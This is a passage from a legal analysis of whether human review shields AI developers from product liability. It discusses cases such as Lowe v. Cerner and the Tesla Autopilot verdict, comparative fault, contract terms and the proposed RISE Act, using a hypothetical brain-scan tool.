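Special Electric had proved neither part. Johns-Manville knew that asbestos was dangerous, but no evidence showed that it knew how much worse crocidolite was, and a Special Electric salesperson had told customers that crocidolite was safer. There was also no evidence that Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. A former employee testified that Johns-Manville had not warned even its own workers before the mid-1970s. The jury had assigned 49 per cent of the fault to Johns-Manville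 and 18 per cent to Special Electric, but the expert buyer's larger share did not release the supplier.

Whether a supplier can reasonably rely on a buyer to pass on a warning depends on how grave the risk is, how likely the buyer is to pass it on, and how easily the supplier could warn people directly. Suppliers may generally presume that others will do their legal duty, but a supplier "cannot reasonably ignore known facts" that suggest a substantial risk that they will not.

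*Webb* concerned buyers who pass on warnings, not reviewers who catch errors, so it applies to the scan tool only by analogy. The court also expressed no view on how its rule applies to a buyer's own employees, and many radiologists are employees of the buyer. Even so, the analogy works against a developer whose own trial found that radiologists miss 30 per cent of wrong drafts, because the developer would have to ignore that known fact to rely on their review. Direct warnings are also easier for software, because a developer can put a notice beside every draft, while a broker of raw asbestos cannot reach everyone who will one day carry a pipe made with it.

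Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye, dissenting in part, would have required the supplier either to warn the buyer or to know that the buyer was actually aware of the danger. She saw no reason to excuse a supplier because the buyer "should" know, when warning the buyer is so easy. Her argument is especially strong for AI, because a developer learns how its tool fails from tests that its customers have not seen, and a radiologist cannot learn the results from training.

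### A warning does not replace a safer design

Suppose the developer's warning was perfect. The patient can still claim that the tool has a design defect, and the rules on expert users give the developer no defence to that claim. (In *Webb* the jury had already rejected a design claim, so the court dealt only with the warning.)

The main authority is comment l to section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. If a maker can reasonably design a risk out of a product, it must do so instead of leaving a significant part of the risk to a warning. The comment's reasons are that warnings may not reach users, and that users may be inattentive or have too little motivation to follow them.

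In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez*, decided by the Texas Supreme Court in 1998, Roberto Martinez was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim when the tyre exploded. A label on the tyre warned against this and showed a worker flying through the air. Martinez ignored every instruction on the label. He thought the rim was 16 inches because he had just taken a 16-inch tyre off it. His family did not criticise the warning. They argued that a stronger bead, the wire loop that holds a tyre to its rim, would have prevented the explosion. Competitors were using one by the early 1980s, and Goodrich adopted it in 1991, a year after making this tyre.

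Goodrich relied on a comment in the older Restatement, under which a product is not defective if it is safe when the user follows the warning. The Texas court refused to adopt that comment and upheld the family's award of actual damages. Under its ruling, a jury should still weigh the warning with everything else, and the plaintiff must show that the safety benefits of the alternative design outweigh its drawbacks, including any new dangers. The dissenting judges thought this warning was good enough to decide the matter without a jury.

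Critics object that comment l rewards people who disregard simple instructions. That may be a fair complaint about Martinez, but it doesn't apply to a patient who never received an instruction.

Developers have a better reply in comment l itself, under which adequate warnings will normally be enough where no reasonable alternative design exists. If nobody can build a tool that finds every small bleed, the developer can argue that warning users was all it could do.

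But the patient only has to propose a tool that offers no draft when it is unsure, not a perfect one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tool gets 1,000 bleeds wrong in 100,000 scans, and radiologists miss 30 per cent of these, or 300. Suppose also that the developer could have made the tool leave the draft blank on the 3,000 hardest scans, which include 600 of the 1,000 bleeds. If radiologists reading those scans unaided miss 10 per cent of the 600, and still miss 30 per cent of the other 400, they miss 60 plus 120, or 180 in total. A jury could reasonably think that this reduction justifies having radiologists read 3,000 scans without a draft. Complaints about AI already tend to take this form. According to Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, plaintiffs now concentrate on how a developer built and tested its system and which safeguards it left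 out.

The same Restatement has a separate rule for prescription drugs and medical devices, section 6(c), which treats a product's design as defective only if reasonable health care providers who knew the product's risks and benefits would not prescribe it for any class of patients. Hardly any useful device fails that test. But not every court accepts section 6(c), and it is unclear whether it covers software that a hospital runs on every scan without a doctor prescribing it for a particular patient.

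### The punch press without a guard

An older New Jersey case concerns a manufacturer that left a safety measure to the buyer. In June 1966, 18-year-old John Bexiga crushed his hand in a punch press made by Havir. The press had no device to keep an operator's hands away from the ram. Trade custom and a state statute made the factory owner responsible for fitting one.

In *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing Corp*, Proctor (1972) wrote for a unanimous court that sent the case back for a new trial. The court held that a manufacturer that can feasibly install a necessary safety device is not immune merely because it expects someone else to install it. It said the public interest requires more than leaving the matter to "the haphazard conduct of the ultimate purchaser". The court also refused to let Havir blame Bexiga for having his hand under the ram, since the purpose of a guard would have been to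 prevent that mistake.

A review requirement resembles the punch press trade's custom of leaving buyers to install the guard, because the developer sells the system and leaves the hospital to check its output. *Bexiga* is particularly useful to patients because a statute put the duty on the buyer, and even that did not entitle Havir to assume that the buyer would carry it out.

The court accepted that Havir could leave guardrails to the factory, because the right guardrail depended on what the factory was making. But a jury could find that Havir should have fitted a control that needed both hands on separate buttons, since that would apparently have suited every normal job. The developer of the scan tool knows exactly what hospitals will use it for, and can build in safeguards for that use. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot design a separate check for each hospital, bank and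 law firm among its customers, so it has a better case for leaving some checks to them.

### When "verify before use" is not enough

The label on Martinez's tyre described what would go wrong and how to avoid it. An instruction to "verify before use" does neither, because it doesn't tell the radiologist which drafts are most likely to be wrong or what the errors look like. A useful warning for the scan tool would state how often it misses small bleeds and in which parts of the brain, and would tell the radiologist to read a scan as carefully when the draft reports no bleed as when there is no draft.

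Disclaimers are even weaker. The Drug and Device Law Blog's *AI Enters the Exam Room* (2026) accepts that "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" is a warning, but predicts plaintiffs will argue that an AI health tool's design makes the warning inadequate. Marketing can also undermine a warning, as it did for Special Electric. If a full reading of a scan takes five minutes and the developer advertises that its tool cuts this to two, a jury may doubt that the developer expected users to read every scan in full.

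Lawyers at Hogan Lovells note that the probabilistic outputs of AI systems complicate the usual approach to warnings. A developer cannot list in advance every scan its tool will get wrong, but it can publish error rates by type of bleed and type of patient, as a drug label gives the frequency of side effects. Boranian's *Yes Virginia, Software Can Be A Product* describes *Lowe v. Cerner*, in which a federal appeal court found enough evidence to support a failure-to-warn claim over hospital software.

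*Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) is much more critical of human review in general. It argues that people in the loop usually do not know what decisions a system can make or how it can malfunction, so they cannot intervene knowledgeably, and that developers may use them as liability shields. This is right about many systems but too broad for the scan tool. A radiologist does not need to know how the tool arrived at "no bleed", because the images show whether there is a bleed.

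The lack of an explanation matters most when the output is the only evidence, as with the tools Htin describes that detect patterns humans cannot see. If such a tool predicts from a normal-looking scan that the patient will have a bleed within a month, its developer cannot reasonably rely on a radiologist to verify the prediction.

A high error rate raises a question about the tool's design, even if the warning is clear. If the scan tool were wrong in one draft out of five and the developer said so plainly, no radiologist could complain of being misled, but the patient would still ask why anyone should sell such a tool. A low error rate makes the warning harder to heed. At the scan tool's actual rate of 1 per cent, a radiologist who reads 50 scans a day encounters a dangerous error only about once every two days.

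### Two strokes after sinus surgery

Two pending suits in Texas could test these rules on a surgical tool, the TruDi Navigation System, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 the company Acclarent announced that TruDi would use machine learning. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) describes a rise in reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after the change. The FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in roughly three years before it. Afterwards the agency received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were reportedly injured. These reports are unconfirmed, may be incomplete, and are not designed to establish causes. The rise could also reflect wider use of the device or more attention to it.

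Erin Ralph had a stroke after sinus surgery in June 2022, and Donna Fernihough had one after an operation that the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1528* (2026) dates to 19 May 2023. Each alleges that TruDi's AI contributed to injuring a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain. Fernihough's complaint also alleges that Acclarent lowered its safety standards to rush the technology to market and aimed for only 80 per cent accuracy in some of it. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury. Reuters could not verify the claims.

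Ralph's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon, according to his own records, "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If that is true, an instruction to verify the instrument's position would have helped only if he had another reliable way to find it. A surgeon in the middle of an operation may have much less to check against than a radiologist, who can go back to the images.

The same surgeon, then a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations. Fernihough alleges that the surgeon had warned the company about unresolved problems before it added the AI. Proving this would help her show that Acclarent knew of the danger, but it could also hurt her failure-to-warn claim. Groban describes cases that manufacturers won because the doctor already knew of the risk. The surgeon's knowledge would be a much weaker defence against a design claim. An 80 per cent target would be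 strong evidence for a design claim, depending on what it measured.

Neither suit has produced a ruling on these points, and other recent decisions offer little guidance. In July 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi dismissed some claims against the maker of a surgical robotic navigation system but let the injured man amend his complaint, according to Mealey's *Miss. Federal Judge Trims Claims Against Surgical Robot Maker But Allows Amendment* (2026). That dispute was over whether he had to cite the state's product liability statute.

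### What the developer's terms can do

Review clauses like those in Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's older business terms affect disputes between the developer and its customer. A hospital that skips the review has broken its contract and will struggle to blame the developer for an error it promised to look for.

Other clauses determine who ultimately bears a loss. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over some period. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses, such as damages it owes a third party. Tschider notes that businesses have long used caps, indemnities and warranty disclaimers to change who pays, and that AI makes the resulting problems more complex.

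Suppose a hospital pays $200,000 a year for the scan tool. The contract caps the developer's liability to the hospital at one year's fees, and the hospital agrees to indemnify the developer against patients' claims. A court awards the patient $5 million, in a state where the patient may collect it all from either company. If the patient collects from the hospital, the hospital can recover at most $200,000 from the developer. If the patient collects from the developer, the developer can demand the $5 million from the hospital. Either way, the patient receives $5 million and the hospital ends up paying at least $4.8 million of it.

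If the hospital is insolvent, the developer still owes the patient $5 million and its indemnity is worth little. Many courts also refuse to make one company pay for another's negligence unless the contract says so clearly, and a large hospital group may have the bargaining power to make the developer indemnify it instead.

The cap does not reduce the patient's award because the patient never agreed to it. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, Buick's main defence in *MacPherson* was that it had no contract with the injured driver, and the court rejected it. A developer that invoked its cap against a patient would have a weaker argument, because it would be asking the court to hold the patient to somebody else's contract.

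The terms may still help the developer as evidence that it told the hospital to check the output, which is a first step toward proving an adequate warning. They are weaker evidence if only the hospital's lawyers read them and the developer had no reason to think the radiologists would hear of them.

The position changes when the injured person is also the customer. Somebody who asks a health chatbot about a headache may have clicked to accept terms that tell users to verify its answers and limit the company's liability. Tschider objects that companies now use such terms to make consumers supervise AI they "do not and cannot understand". Courts do not enforce all of these terms. The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every American state, presumes that a limit on damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unconscionable, and so unenforceable. This rule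 may not apply to chatbots, because they may not count as goods.

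## How courts and juries divide fault between maker and supervisor

When a court accepts that a developer and a reviewer both contributed to an injury, a jury usually decides what percentage of the fault belongs to each. State law determines how those percentages affect what the injured person can recover. Two American cases are the best guides so far. One involved a surgeon who approved a hospital order without noticing that the software had changed it, and the other involved a driver who stopped watching the road while his car was steering itself.

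### An order that started the next morning

On 5 April 2016 Dr Alexandria Booth removed the gall bladder of Michael Taylor, a 25-year-old with sleep apnoea. She wanted the hospital to monitor his blood oxygen continuously while he recovered, so that an alarm would sound if it fell too low. She ordered this through software that Cerner had sold to the Virginia Hospital Center. The software was not AI, but a doctor had to approve what it produced before it took effect.

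The Fourth Circuit's *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022) recounts the evidence in the light most favourable to Taylor. When Booth entered the order at 4:34 p.m., the screen showed that time as the start time. She chose "daily" from one menu and "once" from another. She did not know that "once" automatically set the start time to 10:00 a.m., a time the hospital had chosen to match the way its pharmacy filled medication orders. The screen still showed 4:34 p.m., a display that Cerner had hard-coded and the hospital could not change.

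The software then put the order last on a list of 30 for Booth to approve. The order's entry gave the real start time, 10:00 on 6 April, but the list showed the details of only the first few orders. Booth would have had to scroll across several screens to read the others. The software let her approve all 30 together without doing so, and she signed them.

Nobody monitored Taylor's oxygen continuously that night. Nurses found his vital signs normal at 5:01 a.m. and missed the check due at about 9:00. At around 10:30 Booth found him unresponsive. Lack of oxygen had damaged his brain, and he can no longer walk or bathe independently. Neither side disputed that continuous monitoring would have prevented the injury.

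Taylor's grandmother, Ruby Lowe, settled with the hospital and Booth's employer, and sued Cerner for $50 million for negligent design and failure to warn. The trial judge rejected her claims without a trial, partly because her experts had not ruled out Booth, the nurses and the hospital as causes.

The appeal court reversed that judgment by two votes to one and sent both claims back for trial. Under Virginia law an injury can have several proximate causes, so Lowe did not have to rule out the others. She had to show only that Cerner's negligence was a necessary cause. If Cerner wanted to argue that somebody else's mistake was a superseding cause, it had to prove that the other person's negligence caused the injury without Cerner contributing "in the slightest degree".

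Under another Virginia rule, which matters even more for human review, a later act cannot be a superseding cause if the first wrongdoer's negligence set it in motion. Booth testified that she relied on the time the first screen had shown her and did not expect it to change. If a jury believed her, Cerner would struggle to argue that her lapse was independent of its design. The court left the trial judge to reconsider the defence. Its opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, even in the same circuit.

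### When the review screen is the defect

In *Lowe*, doctors reviewed orders inside the developer's product, not after the product had finished its task, as the shield argument assumes. Cerner, the developer, had decided how the list of orders looked, how much of each order it showed, and whether a doctor could sign an order without opening it.

One of Lowe's experts, Peter Elkin, therefore counted the ability to approve numerous orders without reading them as a design defect, separate from the changed start time. Another, Ross Koppel, called the list "convoluted". Both measured the software against published usability standards, one of which requires "forgiveness", meaning that software should warn users about likely mistakes and help them recover easily. A federal programme had certified Cerner's software as having a safety-enhanced design, but in Virginia a plaintiff can also rely on industry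 standards or on what users reasonably expect. The majority held that a jury could find that both features fell short.

Cerner had also been warned in 2009, when a doctor at another hospital complained that the software had overridden the start time for a patient's medication, delaying it until the next day. Cerner's representatives responded by making the start time brighter on that hospital's screens. The trial judge read the complaint as a request to change a font colour, but the appeal court read it as evidence that Cerner knew its software could override a doctor's order without the doctor noticing.

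The scan tool could have the same kind of fault. Suppose its worklist shows 30 drafts that read "no bleed" and has one button that signs them all. The images appear only if the radiologist clicks on each draft. A radiologist who presses the button has plainly failed to check. But the patient can argue that the developer made this failure easy and describe a safer design, such as one that keeps a draft unsigned until the radiologist has opened the images. The developer can still blame the radiologist for the missed bleed, but if many competent radiologists press the button, their lapses also help prove that the screen is defective.

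This argument has limits. A screen that makes a doctor open each of 30 routine orders wastes time and may teach the doctor to click without reading, and a jury would have to weigh those drawbacks against the errors the screen prevents. Responsibility for the screen can also be divided. The hospital chose the 10:00 default, but the majority relied on the two features that Cerner built in. A developer whose customer switched off a safeguard would have a stronger defense.

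### Many hands

Judge Wilkinson, who dissented, called this a "many hands" case in which the maker's hands were the furthest from the patient. Doctors and nurses routinely monitor blood oxygen and know how to do it. Staff at the hospital had used the software for six years without mishap. The list displayed the correct start time, but Booth did not notice it. According to Wilkinson, she had also chosen from a menu even though she thought none of the options made sense, and had signed the orders even though the wording on the list made her uneasy.

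Wilkinson then listed the hospital's lapses. Taylor's anaesthesiologist had separately ordered the same monitoring in a handwritten note, and nobody acted on it. Booth had ordered checks of Taylor's vital signs every four hours, but the staff let about five and a half hours pass. Nobody questioned the delayed start, although it conflicted with two of Booth's other orders. Wilkinson doubted that these staff would have followed a correct order either.

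The dissent's strongest point concerns factual cause. If the nurses would have ignored an order that started at 4:34 p.m., Cerner's error made no difference. The handwritten note is evidence that they would have. But a note that nobody passed on differs from an active order in the system the nurses used every day, and Koppel's evidence was that the nurses saw something different from what Booth thought she had ordered. A jury could reasonably decide the causation question for either side.

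Wilkinson also objected to the consequences of letting such cases go to trial. A maker must supply a reasonably safe product, not the safest possible one, and one accident in six years seemed to Wilkinson weak proof of a defect. Wilkinson expected jurors who see a young man with brain damage to want to help him. A maker that anticipates their sympathy may pay a large settlement even if its product was sound. Fear of such suits may also keep useful medical products off the market. Wilkinson thought Lowe had sued Cerner only because it had a "deep pocket" and Virginia's limits on malpractice damages had capped her settlement. At the least, Wilkinson would have let the trial judge reconsider the evidence under the correct rule before any jury heard it.

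The claim about six good years is less persuasive than it seems, because a wrong start time injures a patient only if the patient deteriorates during the delay and nobody notices. The software could have delayed many orders without causing an accident. The worry about settlements is harder to dismiss, since a maker that probably did not cause the injury may still settle if the possible award is $50 million.

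### The driver who dropped his phone

A driver supervising a car has seconds to catch an error, while Taylor's nurses had all night. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes a crash on 25 April 2019 in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a dark two-lane road with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but Tesla's instructions require the driver to stay attentive and ready to take over. The car's cruise control was limited to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and raised the speed to 62.

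Then McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not warn McGee or brake. It drove through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

McGee never denied his own fault. He told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking, and later testified that he knew it was his job to watch the road and stop at the sign. But he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and believed it would stop for a parked car.

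Angulo and the estate of Benavides sued Tesla. They argued first that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't meant for. The owner's manual said that Autopilot's steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet it worked on this road. According to the plaintiffs, a Cadillac system already on sale worked only on the roads it was designed for.

The plaintiffs' second complaint was that Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive. In three months McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car withdrew Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. He had already received one strikeout on the drive that ended in the crash. Their third complaint was that the car had detected the obstacles and done nothing.

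They also argued that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately, and that its marketing undermined the warnings it gave. A Tesla commercial had said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's statements, but he had probably watched online videos about the car's features, one of which showed people using the car without their hands on the wheel.

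Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to reject the claims before trial, arguing that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. The plaintiffs' own experts had conceded that an attentive driver would have avoided or lessened the crash and that people run that stop sign without Autopilot. One also admitted that it would be speculative to say McGee would not have been using his phone in an ordinary car. Bloom refused Tesla's request in June 2025. Like the California court in *Ortiz*, she held that the driver's fault did not necessarily make him the only cause. A jury could find that Autopilot's design had encouraged McGee to rely on it, and that he would probably have paid more attention if Tesla had restricted its use or trained him after his strikeouts.

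### Sixty-seven and thirty-three

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that the jurors agreed with the complaints about where Autopilot operated and how it monitored drivers.

The total for compensatory damages, which make up for the victims' losses, was $129 million, according to Hoodline's *Miami Judge Tells Tesla to Pay Up in $243 Million Autopilot Crash* (2026). Angulo's part was $70 million, which leaves $59 million for the death of Benavides. Tesla owed only its own share of each amount:

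- 33 per cent of $70 million is $23.1 million.
- 33 per cent of $59 million is about $19.5 million, the figure that Carrier Management (2026) reports for the estate.

Tesla's share of the compensatory damages totaled about $42.6 million. The other $86.4 million was McGee's share, and because he was not a defendant in this trial, the judgment did not order anyone to pay it. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Punitive damages punish a defendant's own conduct, so McGee's share of the fault did not reduce them. They make up more than four-fifths of the judgment of roughly $243 million.

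Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict. Its motion describes McGee as reckless rather than careless, which matters legally because a reckless failure is more likely to be a superseding cause. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which stopped the cruise control from braking. In the last 75 seconds, the car gave him one audible and four visual alerts. Tesla's tests suggested that no 2019 car could have avoided the collision. Tesla added that the system that detected the Tahoe was only collecting data for future features and could not control the brakes, and that a car that brakes for every object outside its lane will often brake unnecessarily. It argued that its share of the fault, if any, should have been far less than a third.

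Some of Tesla's defense is convincing. The plaintiffs' complaint about emergency braking looks weakest, since apparently no car on sale could do what they say the Tesla should have done. But Tesla also stressed that the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds, when he was groping for his phone. That helps the plaintiffs, because a monitor that checks for hands but not eyes would accept a driver in that position.

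The complaint about roads is also stronger than Tesla admits. Tesla is right that a restriction on Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from speeding or dropping his phone, but a driver who knows he has to steer may leave a dropped phone on the floor. Nobody can prove for certain what McGee would have done, but a civil jury only has to decide what is more likely than not.

Bloom rejected Tesla's motion in February 2026. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858), and the case was still pending in July 2026. Business and insurance groups support Tesla's appeal in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*.

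### Punishing the party with the smaller share

The punitive award may be easier to attack than Tesla's 33 per cent share of fault. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury held the driver primarily responsible and then punished the manufacturer. But the two findings are compatible, because the percentages reflect McGee's part in the crash relative to Tesla's, while punitive damages depend on how bad Tesla's own conduct was. A company can behave very badly and still be less to blame for a particular crash than a driver who was looking at the floor.

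Tesla's better argument is that its conduct was not bad enough to justify punitive damages. Tesla says Florida law allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of a disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter. Earlier in 2025, a Florida appeal court ruled out punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, on evidence that Tesla calls materially identical. Tesla also complains that jurors heard insinuations that it had hidden crash data, although Bloom had already rejected the claim that it withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith.

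Even if punitive damages are justified, the amount may be reduced. Tesla argues that Florida caps them at three times the compensatory damages after the reduction for McGee's fault. That would set the cap at about $128 million (three times $42.6 million) and cut the punitive award by $72 million. If the cap is instead three times the full $129 million, it is $387 million and has no effect. 快科技 (2026), a Chinese technology news outlet, reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeal court to overturn the judgment or at least apply the three-to-one cap. Tesla has also argued that the Constitution limits punitive damages here to the amount of compensatory damages it owes, which would reduce the combined total to about $85 million.

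The uncertainty affects settlements too. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. That decision was sensible for a company expecting to pay only a third of the compensatory damages, but punitive damages brought the judgment to $243 million.

### A trial that Tesla won

Blaming the driver has sometimes worked. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, held in California in 2023, the driver had been drinking, and the jury decided that Tesla was not to blame, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The jurors found no manufacturing defect, so they had no fault to divide.

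The two cases differed in more than whether the driver was drunk or distracted, so the verdicts do not establish a rule based on that difference. The plaintiffs in the California case had to prove a defect in the particular car, whereas those in *Benavides* could accept that Autopilot worked as Tesla intended and attack the design. The victims also differed, and a jury may feel less sympathy for a claim on behalf of the driver who was supposed to be supervising than for one on behalf of somebody standing beside the road. The patient in the scan case is like the bystander, since patients do not supervise the tool.

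### What a percentage is worth

Comparative fault divides responsibility for an injury among several parties by percentage, which sets the share each should ultimately bear. What the injured person can collect depends on whether the state keeps joint and several liability, the older rule that makes each party liable for the whole sum. Under that rule, a party that pays everything can try to recover the others' shares. Without it, each party pays only its own share.

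Suppose the patient in the scan case wins $9 million, and the jury assigns two-thirds of the fault to the radiologist and one-third to the developer. If the radiologist is well insured, the choice of rule makes little difference. The patient receives $9 million, of which the radiologist ends up paying $6 million and the developer $3 million.

Suppose the radiologist practices alone and has only $1 million in insurance and savings. Or suppose the radiologist could pay everything, but a state statute limits a clinician's liability to $2 million. The table shows what each party finally pays, assuming the limit also protects the radiologist against a claim by the developer.

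| | Each pays only its share | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist can pay in full | Developer $3m, radiologist $6m, patient receives $9m | Developer $3m, radiologist $6m, patient receives $9m |
| Radiologist has only $1m | Developer $3m, radiologist $1m, patient receives $4m | Developer $8m, radiologist $1m, patient receives $9m |
| Statute limits radiologist to $2m | Developer $3m, radiologist $2m, patient receives $5m | Developer $7m, radiologist $2m, patient receives $9m |

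The jury's percentages are the same in every row. If the radiologist cannot pay or does not have to, the patient bears the loss under the first rule and the developer bears it under the second.

Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, so Tesla owed only 33 per cent of the compensatory damages. Virginia law is much harsher on developers. The Fourth Circuit stated that when several people's negligence produces a single injury, each is liable for it. This explains part of Wilkinson's complaint about deep pockets. A limit on malpractice damages protects doctors, but in a state with joint liability it also gives a badly injured patient a strong reason to sue the software company.

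Many states combine joint liability with division by fault. California keeps joint liability for economic losses, such as the cost of care, and divides damages for pain and suffering by each defendant's percentage of fault. If $6 million of the patient's $9 million is economic and $3 million is for pain and suffering, a developer with one-third of the fault could have to pay the whole $6 million plus $1 million of the rest. In other states a defendant is jointly liable only if its share of fault passes a threshold, often half, so a developer there gains a lot from persuading the jury that the reviewer was mainly to blame.

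The split can also depend on who is in court. Jurors in some states may assign fault to a person who is not a defendant, as they did with McGee. Lawyers call this the "empty chair" because the absent person is not there to dispute the blame. If the hospital settles and the developer is the only defendant left, the developer has an incentive to blame the hospital, and the patient has to defend the hospital's conduct to protect the award.

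### Whom people blame when both were wrong

One verdict is weak evidence of what other juries would do, so experiments are useful. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human. The researchers worried that juries might therefore be too lenient on faulty cars. The 67/33 split in *Benavides* fits this pattern, though many unbiased people would have reached a similar split given the evidence against McGee.

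A radiology experiment closely resembles the scan case. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 652 American adults whether a hypothetical radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed had met the duty of care. When the case involved no AI, 56.3 per cent sided with the patient. When an AI tool had also missed the bleed, 50.0 per cent did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the tool had found the bleed, the figure rose to 72.9 per cent.

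A tool that made the same mistake therefore did very little to protect the radiologist. The radiologist fared better when participants also learned that only 1 per cent of the tool's negative results were wrong, which cut the share siding with the patient to 34.0 per cent. People seem to find it more reasonable to trust a tool when they know it is rarely wrong. Among another 682 participants, who read a similar story about a missed cancer, disclosing the error rate had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

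A developer should be careful about taking comfort from this, because the participants judged only the radiologist and nobody asked them to divide fault with the company that built the tool. Someone who excuses the radiologist for trusting a reliable product might blame the developer for the missed bleed, or might decide that nobody was careless. The participants also answered alone after reading a short case description, while real jurors hear witnesses for days and must reach agreement.

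### Is a third of the fault a shield?

A developer that pays a third of the damages has still lost on causation, so it has not escaped liability as the shield argument promises. Dividing fault with the reviewer only reduces what the developer owes, though the reduction can be large. In *Benavides* it cut Tesla's compensatory damages by $86.4 million. In a state like Florida, the developer keeps the reduction even if the reviewer has no money.

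Courts and juries divide fault separately for each injury, but a developer's tool is used in thousands of places. The developer can therefore share fault for the mistakes of every radiologist who uses the tool, each of whom answers only for their own. In the scan case, 300 errors reach patients. If all 300 patients were seriously hurt, won equal damages and collected a third from the developer, the developer would pay as much as if it had been wholly responsible for 100 of the injuries.

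The developer's share may not stay at a third either. The developer learns from the first lawsuit, if it had not already learned from its own tests, how reviewers fail and what can result. The 2009 complaint gave Cerner this information, although it did not mention an injured patient. If a developer leaves its tool and review screen unchanged after a verdict, the next jury has a reason to assign it more of the blame.

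## Statutes that grant or refuse developers a shield

Courts apply the general rules of negligence and product liability unless a legislature has set a different rule, and few have. The Texas statute on AI diagnosis and the federal rule for Medicare Advantage insurers both require review by a professional. Neither addresses the developer's liability when that review fails, so the ordinary rules on superseding cause and shared fault still apply. A few newer laws and bills do address it, and they differ sharply on whether to shield the developer.

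### Immunity when a professional uses the tool

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, a U.S. Senate bill, comes closest to writing the shield argument into law. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced it as S. 2081 on 12 June 2025. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors that its product makes while a "learned professional" uses it to serve a client. Learned professionals are licensed people with specialised training and a duty of care to clients, such as doctors, lawyers and engineers. Drivers supervising Autopilot and most managers who read Workday's ratings are not learned professionals, so the bill would not protect developers when these people use their systems.

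The bill's definition of "error" covers untrue, deceptive, invented or incomplete output, if a reasonable developer could foresee that its flaws would cause harm. It also covers a product's failure to do something it expressly or implicitly purports to be able to do.

This reverses the usual role of foreseeability. In a negligence claim, the patient in the scan case has to show that the developer could have foreseen the tool's mistake, but under the bill the same evidence would help the developer claim immunity. Read literally, the immunity doesn't cover a false output that nobody could have foreseen, so a developer might be strictly liable for an unforeseeable failure but immune for the failures it expected. The clause about promised functions probably removes most of this disparity, since a developer that sells a tool to find bleeds represents that the tool can find them.

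The developer receives the immunity only if it makes certain disclosures. Before deployment, it must publish a model card describing the product's training data, testing, performance and limitations. It must also publish the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including any hidden text the model receives before a user's question. It may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear and conspicuous documentation of the product's known limitations, failure modes and appropriate uses.

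The bill gives no immunity for recklessness or wilful misconduct, and state claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation survive. A developer can also lose protection by failing to update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material way in which the product fails. Missing the deadline removes protection only if the delay is a proximate cause of harm that occurs after the deadline, a condition missing from VentureBeat's (2025) description of the shield. A patient would therefore have to show that the radiologist would have acted differently after reading the new document, which is hard to prove if radiologists do not read such documents.

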